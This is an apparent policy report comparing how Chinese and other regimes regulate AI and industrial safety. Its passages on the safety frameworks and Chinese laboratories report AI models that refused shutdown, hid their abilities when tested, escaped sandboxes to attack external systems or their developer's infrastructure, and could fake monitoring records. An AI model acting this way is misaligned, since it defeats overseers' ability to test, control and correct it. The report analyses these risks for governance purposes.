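Under the 2024 version of TC260's standard, a developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank that covers 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The list of risks starts with violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and also includes discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. TC260 also tells developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but the standard includes no test for any of this. A 90% pass mark would make little sense for such dangers anyway,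 because it allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That many political failures would embarrass the censors, but even one usable recipe for a pathogen could cause a catastrophe.

The CAC frequently enforces its rules on AI. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2025, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items of illegal content. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) reports that enforcement intensified again in 2026, largely because of the labelling rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC penalised ByteDance's video editor Jianying and image generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations. No American regulator has acted against AI products on a comparable scale, but these cases mostly concerned banned content and missing labels, not dangerous capabilities.

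### Pressure without a formal order

Officials often get what they want without using these rules. They can summon a company's executives and tell them what to change. In April 2021, regulators summoned 34 internet companies at once and gave them a month to correct their conduct.

The Communist Party also has a presence inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with three or more members, including private firms. These organisations give the party a source of information and a way to pass on its wishes, though outsiders know little about what they do inside AI laboratories.

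The state can also buy a very small stake with special rights, often called a golden share. In 2021 an investment vehicle linked to the CAC bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors, whereas an ordinary investor with 1% would have almost no influence. Alvin Wang Graylin writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that central and local governments are now seeking shares in AI start-ups, and that companies that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership could put off foreign customers.

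Individuals are easier to pressure than companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Such limits also make it harder for a developer to move its work abroad.

These methods are quick but leave few public records, so other developers may learn as little from them as they did from the American order against Fable.

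### The campaign against the platform companies

The party's campaign against internet platforms between 2020 and 2022 is the best evidence of what it can do to a large technology company. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly accused financial regulators of stifling innovation. Ant Group, the payments company Ma controlled, was about to raise at least $34 billion in what would have been the largest stock market flotation in history. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to begin.

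In December 2020 the market regulator opened an investigation into Alibaba for pressing merchants to sell only on its site. Less than four months later, it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales. The European Commission took more than six years to go from opening its case on Google's shopping service to imposing a fine of similar size.

The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021, although the CAC had reportedly suggested that it wait. Two days later the CAC announced a cybersecurity review, and two days after that it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. A year later it fined the company 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for mishandling personal data. The CAC's private suggestions do not always work, as Didi's listing shows, but its response to Didi explains why few companies have ignored one since.

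Alibaba's demands on merchants had been common knowledge for years, and its competitor JD.com had sued over them in 2017. Officials knew about the practice and what was wrong with it, but they did not act until the political leadership turned against the platforms. Before 2020, then, China was much like a country that detects breaches but does not punish them, and its ability to punish a company in four months did not help the merchants.

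The campaign also frightened investors and founders who had nothing to do with monopolies. Alibaba's share price in New York fell by about four-fifths between October 2020 and October 2022, and Chinese technology companies together lost more than $1 trillion in value. Covid lockdowns and American threats to delist Chinese companies explain part of these losses, so the campaign's exact share is unknown.

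The leadership then changed course. In March 2022 Vice-Premier Liu He promised more market-friendly policies. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant about 7 billion yuan and signalled that the campaign was over. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, to encourage them.

### Zhang's dynamic pyramid

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains these swings in *High Wire* (2024) with what she calls a dynamic pyramid model, whose three features are hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

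The hierarchy runs from the top leaders through the regulatory agencies to the companies. The leaders cannot follow every industry closely, so they rely on the agencies, which look to the leaders for signals. This makes regulation volatile. While the leaders want growth, officials who attack a successful company risk their careers, so problems accumulate. Once the leaders become alarmed, looking soft is riskier, and several agencies act at once and go too far. The system is fragile because companies and courts can do little to moderate the overreaction. The crackdown continues until the economic damage is bad enough for the leaders to notice, and then they reverse it.

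China's record on AI up to spring 2026 mostly fits the lenient phase. The April 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data, but the final version asked them only to take effective measures to improve it. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI that created no new obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

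Regulators softened another rule in April 2026, this time on AI companions. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that the draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal, while the final text only requires the company to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The final rule is stricter on children, however, and bans virtual partners for minors. In the same month, two articles in state media argued against passing a general AI law yet.

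If Zhang's model is right, officials will tolerate a growing danger from AI until something goes badly wrong, and will then act very fast. Zhang has warned in an article on China's AI rules that light regulation could lag behind the technology and allow accidents. Acting this late is tolerable with monopolies, since merchants still benefit if regulators fine a monopolist ten years late, but it would be close to useless against a catastrophe that nobody can reverse.

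Two things fit the model less well. First, China has never been lenient about political content, and the CAC issued its rules on it before any crisis. The party can evidently regulate early and steadily when it sees a danger to itself. Second, Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026 that measures to prevent loss of control must keep up with the technology. Agencies have since paid more attention to the subject, as the model would predict, but without waiting for a disaster in China. If binding rules follow before one happens, China will have broken the pattern.

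### The safety frameworks

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. The second version divided risks into five levels, from low to "extremely serious" (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in that version about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI.

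The third version, which officials launched in Jinan on 14 September 2026, goes further. The Chinese text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself and may develop beyond human prediction and control. One of its five governing principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times. A box on unexpected behaviour describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities when they detected a test, and broke out of isolation into real external systems to get better scores. The box names no company, but the last case closely resembles the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

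The same document calls promoting innovation the first priority. It also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official who talks about AI safety may have several very different dangers in mind.

The framework is voluntary guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, still expects it to have some effect, because regulators can judge companies against it (华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has avoided issuing new binding law since its generative AI rules and maintains its influence through TC260's documents.

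In November 2026 officials announced safety standards that would cover AI from development to deployment, along with legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, found no timetable and no finished rules. If the standards become compulsory and apply during development, they would close the gap the 2023 regulation left.

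China had nearly 200 important AI standards by August 2026, according to its industry ministry (闫, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026). The market regulator says China has also led work on 78 international AI standards, 49 of them for particular applications such as smart cities and manufacturing (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). Many of these standards exist to help companies sell compatible products, so the totals don't measure safety.

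One binding rule applies to projects before release. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies finalised measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to have an ethics committee review AI projects before work begins. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An earlier draft asked institutions to set up committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped this qualification. A company's own committee may be reluctant to stop the company's most important project. The technical standards for these reviews are still being prepared.

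| Instrument | Binding on developers | Main concern | Applies before public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Yes | Content of public services | Only as a condition of release |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Yes | Passing off AI content as real | No |
| Ethics review measures (2026) | Yes | Research ethics, with extra review of high-risk projects | Yes |
| Safety framework 3.0 (2026) | No | Wide range, including loss of control | Yes, as advice |
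| Standards announced in November 2026 | Not yet known | Safety from development to deployment | Planned |

### What judges may do

In September 2026 China's highest court issued a 24-article document telling lower courts how to decide disputes about AI. The Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) notes that the document had to rely on existing statutes because China has no dedicated AI law.

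Developers and providers are normally liable only if they were at fault, unless a statute sets a stricter rule. To decide fault, a judge should consider how autonomous the system is, how serious the risk was, and what the company did, or could technically have done, to prevent the harm. If a chatbot defames someone, the provider is liable if it fails to act in time after the victim notifies it. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, adds that under the official commentary, developers and providers owe a greater duty of care as their systems become more autonomous, and that the court is stricter about robots than about software.

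A Chinese company in Hugging Face's position could use these rules to argue that the developer knew its agents were capable of hacking and could have built a better sandbox. This would be hard to prove, since the evidence would be on the developer's computers. The notification rule would not help either, because it only works if the victim can complain while there is still time to stop the harm.

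According to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), judges can excuse a developer from liability for providing free open-source code modules if the developer has openly explained the modules' functions and safety risks. This exception appears among the rules on intellectual property, and it is unclear whether it would protect a company whose open model helped someone attack a power station. The court deliberately left other disputed questions open, such as whether training on copyrighted works is fair use.

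### What officials and laboratories do in practice

Graylin's conversations at the 2026 WAIC suggest a large gap between the framework and everyday practice. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. The laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research problem of their own, and many already found the existing rules burdensome. They gave little priority to loss of control. Several people blamed American chip restrictions, arguing that a laboratory short of computing power will cut corners on testing. That may be true, but anyone who wants more chips also has an interest in making this argument.

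Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more hopeful than Graylin. He thought Xi's remarks on safety were groundbreaking and saw a growing network of institutions able to test frontier models. The two accounts are compatible because Triolo mostly describes the evaluators, while Graylin describes the companies and their regulators. Triolo also found little public evidence that the most capable evaluator, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, can demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether the CAC clears a model.

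Other evidence suggests that attention to the dangers of advanced AI is growing slowly from a low base. Around the end of 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that advanced AI could escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). By September 2026, the CAC itself was drawing attention to loss of control and to the use of AI in biology (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, 2026). But a research centre under the industry ministry began work in July on a new safety benchmark that listed content safety first among its six dimensions. The other five were value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness (Chen, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, 2026).

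In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments of their own, which closely followed those that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul. DeepSeek did not join a second round the following summer. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance in other countries was uneven.

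Some companies did more in 2026. Zhipu, which had signed in Seoul, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. MiniMax found that its M4 model could escape from sandboxes and attack the company's own infrastructure. It removed some capabilities from the public version and offered them only to a few approved Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Around the start of December, DeepSeek published a policy for managing systemic risks, with stricter safety conditions for releasing its most advanced models.

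These are real precautions, and MiniMax admitted more about its own model than compliance required. But they do not yet prove that anyone has kept the 2024 commitments. DeepSeek's policy is too new for outsiders to know whether it would delay a profitable release. MiniMax decided for itself what was too dangerous to publish, just as an American developer does under California's SB 53.

### Why the party's orders do not always arrive

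Chinese ministries can block one another much as legislators do in a democracy. The ethics review measures needed the agreement of ten bodies, and the rule on AI companions needed that of five. Ministries also duplicate one another's work. The industry ministry's research centre justified its new benchmark by saying that current frameworks do not meet complex safety needs, although TC260 has been writing frameworks and standards for years. A developer may therefore have to pass two overlapping sets of tests, and neither body is accountable for a danger that both sets omit.

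Local governments offer AI companies offices, computing power and introductions to city and provincial leaders, and they have their own reasons to go easy on these companies. Graylin reports that superiors judge city and provincial leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. An official who delays a local company's model does worse on the first three, while the accident that the delay might have prevented could happen years later in another province. Risse notes that Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangdong have their own, somewhat more permissive AI rules, but that the central authorities approved these experiments and can end them. There is no well-documented case of a local office knowingly clearing a dangerous model, so the argument for local leniency rests on incentives.

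The central government's targets push in the same direction. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, and forecasters expect the wider industry to exceed 10 trillion by 2030 (People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026)). Officials have to explain why they missed such a target, while the accidents they prevent go unnoticed.

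No Chinese court can make the party keep to a safety rule. The Supreme People's Court presents its opinion as a way to carry out party policy and begins it with the duty to follow Xi Jinping Thought. Judges can order a company to compensate a victim, but they can't order the leadership to stop a military AI project or publish a test result. Risse observes that Chinese data laws restrain citizens and companies in their dealings with one another but leave the state's own access to data without meaningful independent oversight. Alibaba and Didi both accepted their fines without going to court. A system in which companies never win secures obedience well, but it also deprives officials of a way to discover their mistakes.

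The government also cannot recall the leading models that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have released by publishing their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. TC260 acknowledges in its framework that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy.

The government has started to consider earlier controls. In October 2026 it proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, which would also apply when a company deploys a model containing them abroad. Foreigners could still use such models through an online interface, where the developer keeps the weights and can cut off access (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). The stated concerns are national security and competition with the United States, but such rules would give officials a reason to examine a model before its release, and they could also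 check it for catastrophic risks.

### The argument that China could move faster

Some analysts think these weaknesses matter less than they seem to, because China could adopt strict controls within months if its leaders decided to. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in 2023 that Chinese regulators build each AI rule on earlier ones and reuse tools such as the algorithm registry. The CAC already has provincial offices, issues filing numbers and can refuse clearance. To test whether models could help someone make biological weapons, it would mainly need new test questions, a much stricter pass mark and biologists. California would need to pass a new law, which would probably be challenged in court.

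The party also has its own reasons to do this. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that a global disaster would hurt both China's people and its rulers, so the party should favour cheap precautions. It rates the safety and transparency practices of China's frontier developers below even xAI's, and suggests that a binding Chinese law at least as strong as SB 53 would make the government's calls for international cooperation more believable. Kristy Loke, a researcher who contributed to the WAIC report with Graylin and Triolo, sees no sign that Chinese regulators are reckless. She thinks they have banned clear misuse while leaving room for experiments, and she expects them to treat open models the same way.

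The Chinese government can act quickly against companies, as it did against Ant and Didi. That speed would be especially valuable after an incident that frightened the leadership without doing permanent damage, such as an AI agent escaping before engineers shut it down. But the American government also acted within days when it restricted Anthropic's Fable model, so China's advantage is greater in setting up a permanent system than in responding to a single emergency.

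China's leaders would still need an accurate warning before they acted, and the officials who would have to deliver it have growth targets to meet. The leaders would also have to keep the controls in place when they became expensive. They relented in their campaign against the platforms after less than two years because of economic trouble. They could relax a test for dangerous capabilities just as quickly if growth was poor or an American laboratory pulled ahead, and no court, opposition party or newspaper in China could make them explain why.

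## What coal mines, reactors, aircraft and epidemics show about regimes and safety

Frontier AI has not yet caused a disaster large enough to show whether democratic or authoritarian states are better at preventing one. Mines, reactors, aircraft and epidemics have killed many people under both kinds of regime. Researchers have found ways to check some governments' figures from outside, which matters when those governments have reasons to hide the real ones.

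### Political connections and workplace deaths in China

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied 276 companies listed on the Chinese stock market between 2008 and 2013, in dangerous industries such as mining, chemicals and construction. They counted a company as politically connected if one of its top executives had been a vice-mayor of its home city or held a government post at least as senior. Their records cover 1,332 deaths.

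| | Connected companies | Unconnected companies |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 employees per year | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Chance of a reported major safety violation in a year without deaths | 0% | 4.6% |
| The same chance in a year with deaths | 16% | 15.8% |
| Fall in the death rate after officials' promotion came to depend on safety | 86% | 30% |

Connected companies were larger and more often state-owned. After controlling for size, ownership, industry, province and year, Fisman and Wang still found that their death rate was two to three times that of unconnected companies. The gap also appeared within the same company when a connected executive arrived or left, so it is not only the result of former officials joining dangerous firms.

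One explanation, suggested by the figures on violations, is that political connections keep inspectors away before an accident but do not protect the company afterwards. These figures cover only companies that gained or lost a connected executive. In years without deaths, newspapers reported no major violations at connected companies, but in years with deaths they reported them as often as at unconnected ones. The difference in years without deaths rests on a handful of reports, so it could be due to chance. Companies also do not acquire political connections at random, and the sample leaves out private firms, where more workers probably die.

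Who supervises the inspectors also seems to matter. In March 1998 the Chinese government handed management of its main state coal mines to the provinces, and in February 2001 it set up a national agency that took back safety supervision. Jia and Nie's *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017) found that death rates were higher under provincial control, especially where the official in charge of safety was a native of the province and could more easily make deals with mine owners. An earlier draft, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (2011), which covers 1995 to 2005, put the death rate under native officials at about double that under outsiders. The published version says only that decentralisation "is correlated with" more deaths. The provinces had control only once, for about three years, and something else in that period may have made the mines more dangerous.

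Both studies compare places and companies within one authoritarian state, so they cannot show that a democracy would have done better. In 2007 at least 3,598 people died in Chinese coal mines and 34 in American ones, although China produced only a little over twice as much coal. Much of that gap probably came from wealth, machinery and decades of regulation, since 3,242 miners died in American coal mines in 1907, when the United States produced far less coal than China did a century later.

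### When promotion depends on safety

In 2004 the central government gave each province a ceiling on accidental deaths. Provinces then began to adopt "no safety, no promotion" rules, which denied promotion to officials who missed their targets. Fisman and Wang found that the death rate then fell much further at politically connected companies than at unconnected ones. Deaths were falling across the country anyway, but this difference suggests that the rules made inspectors less lenient with connected companies. An authoritarian government can change its officials' incentives this way without passing a law or winning an election.

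The targets also gave officials a reason to falsify their figures. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), by the same two economists, found that many provinces reported deaths just below the ceiling Beijing had set for them, and few reported deaths just above it. Accurate reporting would not produce such a sharp drop at the ceiling. Both studies can be right, because officials can prevent some deaths and hide others, but nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement was real. Where the promotion rules applied, connected companies also received fewer pollution fines than unconnected ones, so they may have found another use for their influence.

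When superiors rank officials against one another, the officials may also aim only to do no worse than their rivals. *Neighborhood Effects in Bureaucracy* (Shi and Xi, 2016) found that deaths from coal mine disasters in a Chinese city rose and fell with deaths in the cities whose leaders were competing with that city's leaders for promotion.

### The explosion at Liushenyu

Chinese mines have become much safer since those studies, but a gas explosion killed 82 people at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi province on 22 May 2026. The number of miners underground was twice the number posted at the mine's entrance, according to 王 (2026), *82人遇难2人失联*.

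The mine kept one set of drawings for inspectors and another for production, according to China's state news agency (新华社's *山西又一干部涉82死矿难被查* (2026)). It hid illegal tunnels behind doors of wire mesh and sacking, sprayed to look like rock, and workers shut the doors when lookouts warned of an inspection. Regulators had fined the mine in 2025 for hidden workings and had stationed safety supervisors at the company, but neither measure stopped the concealment. The county's party chief had visited a few months before the explosion (Phoebe Zhang's *In China's coal country, party chief called to account after fatal safety failures* (2026)). In July, anti-corruption investigators opened a case against the head of the national mine safety agency's Shanxi bureau (ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026)).

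Hidden workings were common. China Youth Daily reports that mines in 14 of China's 24 coal-producing provinces admitted to having them during a 2023 campaign, and that the national agency cleared 510. One miner told the newspaper that team leaders sent some workers down without tracking cards, and thought they did this to get round a limit on the number of people underground. If so, a limit meant to protect miners led to some of them going untracked, which made them harder to find after an explosion.

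The state does catch some of this deception. In March 2026 a national monitoring system detected that a methane sensor at a mine in Xinjiang had failed to sound an alarm, and inspectors found that someone had moved it and switched off its warning function. A member of the public told inspectors that another mine had concealed how many people it sent underground. Each mine had to stop production and pay 1.73 million yuan (about $240,000). Both cases appear in *新疆应急管理厅公布曝光8起矿山领域违法违规典型案例* (2026), an article in 法治日报, China's main legal newspaper.

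Punishment is harsher after a disaster. In October 2026 courts sentenced 41 people over fatal accidents at iron mines in Shanxi, for offences that included bribery and failing to report accidents (China Daily's *41 sentenced over fatal mine accidents* (2026)). After Liushenyu, the Shanxi government proposed closing mines that refuse to give up their hidden workings and banning them from contracting out underground work. China can clearly learn from an accident it has admitted, but Liushenyu's owners had already been caught once and carried on.

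### Checking a government's figures from space

The economist Luis Martínez looked for concealment in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022). He compared the economic growth reported by governments with satellite records of night-time light for 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. Richer economies generally give off more light. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did. Martínez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so one that announced 5% would really have grown by about 3.7%.

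Martínez found that economic differences between autocracies and democracies, such as in the number of factories or street lights, did not explain the gap. The gap was also larger when governments had more to gain from exaggerating. For example, it appeared once a country had become too rich to qualify for a type of cheap development loan and so no longer had a reason to look poor. The 35% is an average, so it cannot show that a particular government lied. It is also based on growth figures, and an accident may be easier or harder to hide than a recession.

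### A known fault at Chernobyl

The Soviet Union knew of a dangerous fault in its RBMK reactors before one exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons, but the RBMK's rods had graphite sections underneath. When a rod entered from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there briefly sped up. If nearly all the rods were raised, pressing the emergency shutdown button could cause a power surge.

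Engineers saw this effect in 1983, during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at the reactor that later exploded. According to *INSAG-7* (1992), a review by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers that includes the findings of two Soviet inquiries, the designers informed other plants and promised changes, but had not made them three years later. The operators on duty did not understand the danger. The industry had also failed to pass on the lessons of a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad.

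Soviet officials told foreign experts in August 1986 that the operators were mainly to blame for the Chernobyl accident. The authorities started modifying their other reactors to correct the design fault soon afterwards, but a Soviet commission did not publicly put much of the blame on the design until 1991.

American engineers had ignored a similar warning. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned in a memo that this could be disastrous in other circumstances, but the company did not alert its customers. In March 1979 the same mistake helped melt part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission published the story of the memo seven months later. American openness did not get the warning to the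 people who needed it, but it made the failure public about four years sooner than in the Soviet case.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a more recent failure in a democracy. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. This gives the FAA access to expertise it could hardly afford to duplicate, but those employees are paid by the company they are checking.

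Boeing had equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down if a sensor showed it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House of Representatives' transport committee, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result, and it persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

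A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then calculated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way and killed another 157.

China grounded the plane the next day, the European Union a day later, and the United States a day after that. China's regime may not explain its speed, since the EU also acted before the United States did. Unlike the United States, neither had certified a plane built by its own manufacturer, so it was easier for them to admit that the certification had been wrong.

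Indonesian investigators, newspapers, whistleblowers and the House committee, which obtained about 600,000 pages of documents, revealed the causes. Boeing changed the software to compare readings from two sensors, and the FAA allowed the plane to fly again in November 2020. A month later Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems, gives the FAA more say over which of their employees act on its behalf, and penalises managers who pressure those employees. The reforms dealt with one failure at Boeing but left others in its factories, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts.

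### Democracy and deaths from Covid-19

Covid-19 allows a broader comparison because nearly every country faced the same virus within a few months. In *Democracy and COVID-19 Outcomes* (2021), Karabulut and co-authors found that more democratic countries reported more infections but had a lower death rate among reported cases. These results are hard to interpret because a country that tests widely finds more mild cases, which raises its reported infections and lowers its fatality rate even if the same number of people die.

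Deaths are a better measure, but governments count them differently. A Covid death is reported only if someone tests the patient, a doctor names the virus as the cause, and officials publish the result. Estimates of excess deaths avoid this problem by comparing deaths from all causes with the number expected in a normal year. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, while governments had reported 5.4 million Covid deaths. In Russia the estimate was more than three times the reported figure, and in India nearly ten times.

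In *Does 'Data Fudging' Explain the Autocratic Advantage?* (2022), Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper found that autocracies appeared to do better than democracies in reported deaths but not in excess deaths. They attribute the difference to autocratic governments that understated their death counts and a press that could not contradict them.

However, a gap between the two figures does not prove that anyone lied. Many people in India die at home without a doctor, and the government did not have a complete register of deaths even before the pandemic. Countries with poor registers are also often less democratic, so researchers can mistake a weak state for a dishonest one. They have to estimate excess deaths from other data where the records are worst, so the estimates are least reliable in the countries where the question matters most.

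State capacity seems to explain some of the differences in deaths themselves, but nobody has established how much. *State Capacity in Responding to COVID-19* (Serikbayeva et al., 2021) found that countries with more effective governments had fewer deaths early in the pandemic. A comparison of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (Bollyky et al., 2022) found that official scores for pandemic preparedness barely predicted how countries fared. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another more, and where there was less corruption. The United States and New Zealand are both democracies, but the United States, which ranked first in the world for preparedness in 2019, had far more excess deaths per person. New Zealand had fewer deaths in 2020 and 2021 than in normal years.

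China's COVID-19 death toll would look very low in a study that ended in 2021, but much higher in one that included early 2023. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, who had warned colleagues about the new disease, but strict lockdowns then kept deaths very low for almost three years. The government abruptly abandoned the lockdowns in December 2022, before enough old people had been fully vaccinated. It reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks. Xiao and co-authors (2023) used university obituaries and internet searches to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths in two months, with a range of 0.7 to 4.4 million.

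### What carries over to AI

Investigators could count the dead in all these cases, and satellites or death registers could sometimes expose a false figure. AI has no equally good check, because satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its models can do. Mines, planes and reactors also had many accidents, each in a particular place, so regulators could study one accident and change the remaining mines, planes or reactors.

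Suppose that a flaw keeps causing accidents until the government fixes it, and that after each accident a democracy fixes it with a probability of 0.8 and an autocracy with a probability of 0.3. With these invented numbers, the democracy would suffer 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 accidents on average and the autocracy 1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3, so a free press and independent inquiries would prevent about two accidents. But both countries suffer the first one, so the democracy's greater ability to learn from accidents doesn't help if the first is irreversible.

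Democracies could keep their advantage if smaller accidents came first. Suppose three near misses precede a catastrophe, and each leads to a repair with probability 0.5 in a democracy and 0.2 in an autocracy. The flaw survives all three with probability 0.5³ ≈ 13% in the democracy and 0.8³ ≈ 51% in the autocracy. This assumes that officials hear about near misses and take them seriously. At Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl and with the 737 MAX, somebody had noticed the fault beforehand, but neither kind of regime acted in time. Democracy made a clearer difference to what the public learnt afterwards.

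American aviation does have a way to collect such warnings. Since 1976, pilots and other staff have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The FAA generally does not punish them for an unintentional breach if they report it promptly. A similar system for AI engineers could collect reports of incidents that fall below the threshold in California's law. It would work better in a country where engineers trust the promise of confidentiality.

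China's rules on promotion would be harder to transfer to AI. They worked, as far as they did, because workplace deaths were frequent enough for superiors to judge officials on them every year. Suppose an official tolerates a 1% annual risk of an AI catastrophe during a five-year term. There is about a 95% chance (0.99⁵) that no catastrophe happens, so the official would very likely look as successful as a careful one. Superiors would have to judge officials on their precautions instead, such as whether engineers had tested the sandbox, but a company can stage these convincingly for an inspector, as happened at the Liushenyu mine.

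Automatic monitoring might be harder to fool than a visiting inspector. Regulators could require an AI company to send them records of what its agents do during tests, much as Chinese mines transmit methane readings. The company could still tamper with the records, as the mine in Xinjiang did with its sensor, and a sufficiently capable agent could fake them without the company's help.

The 737 MAX also shows the value of a second regulator with no stake in the first one's decision. The Chinese and European authorities could ground the plane because airlines were flying it in their airspace, but they would have no similar power over an AI model still in internal testing abroad.

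## Governments as customers and owners of AI companies

Many governments have a conflict of interest over AI because they buy from the developers they oversee. Nemitz counts such state clients among the obstacles to holding technology companies to account. In the Gulf, rulers also own AI companies. The United States had a similar conflict over nuclear power when the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated it. Critics complained that the commission usually put promotion first, and Congress split the agency in 1974.

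### Why a good customer may be a lenient regulator

A government that buys AI gets abilities it could not quickly build for itself. It often gets secrecy too, since military contracts may be classified and police contracts may protect the supplier's trade secrets. After a few years it depends on the supplier, because its staff know the product, its records are in the supplier's format, and an order to withdraw a model would interrupt its own work. The Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to the news site Nextgov.

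A government can be tied to an AI company in three ways, and each gives the government some power over the company but also a reason to be lenient with it.

| Role of the state | Reason to be lenient | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Strict rules may delay or remove tools that its own staff use | Can set conditions in contracts and buy elsewhere |
| Supplier of data | An inquiry might reveal how officials collected and shared the data | Can cut off access to the data |
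| Owner | Fines and delays reduce the value of its own shares | Can appoint directors and replace managers |

A government that is both a customer and an owner of an AI company has more reason to be lenient than a government that is only one of these. Suppose, using invented figures, that delaying a risky model would prevent an expected $300 million of harm. A government that uses the model would lose $100 million worth of work, so it should still order the delay. A government that owns half the company would bear half of a $500 million loss in profits, or $250 million, and should also order it. A government that does both would lose $350 million, so it would be better off allowing the release. A decent official would consider more than the government's own losses, but the official's superiors might not.

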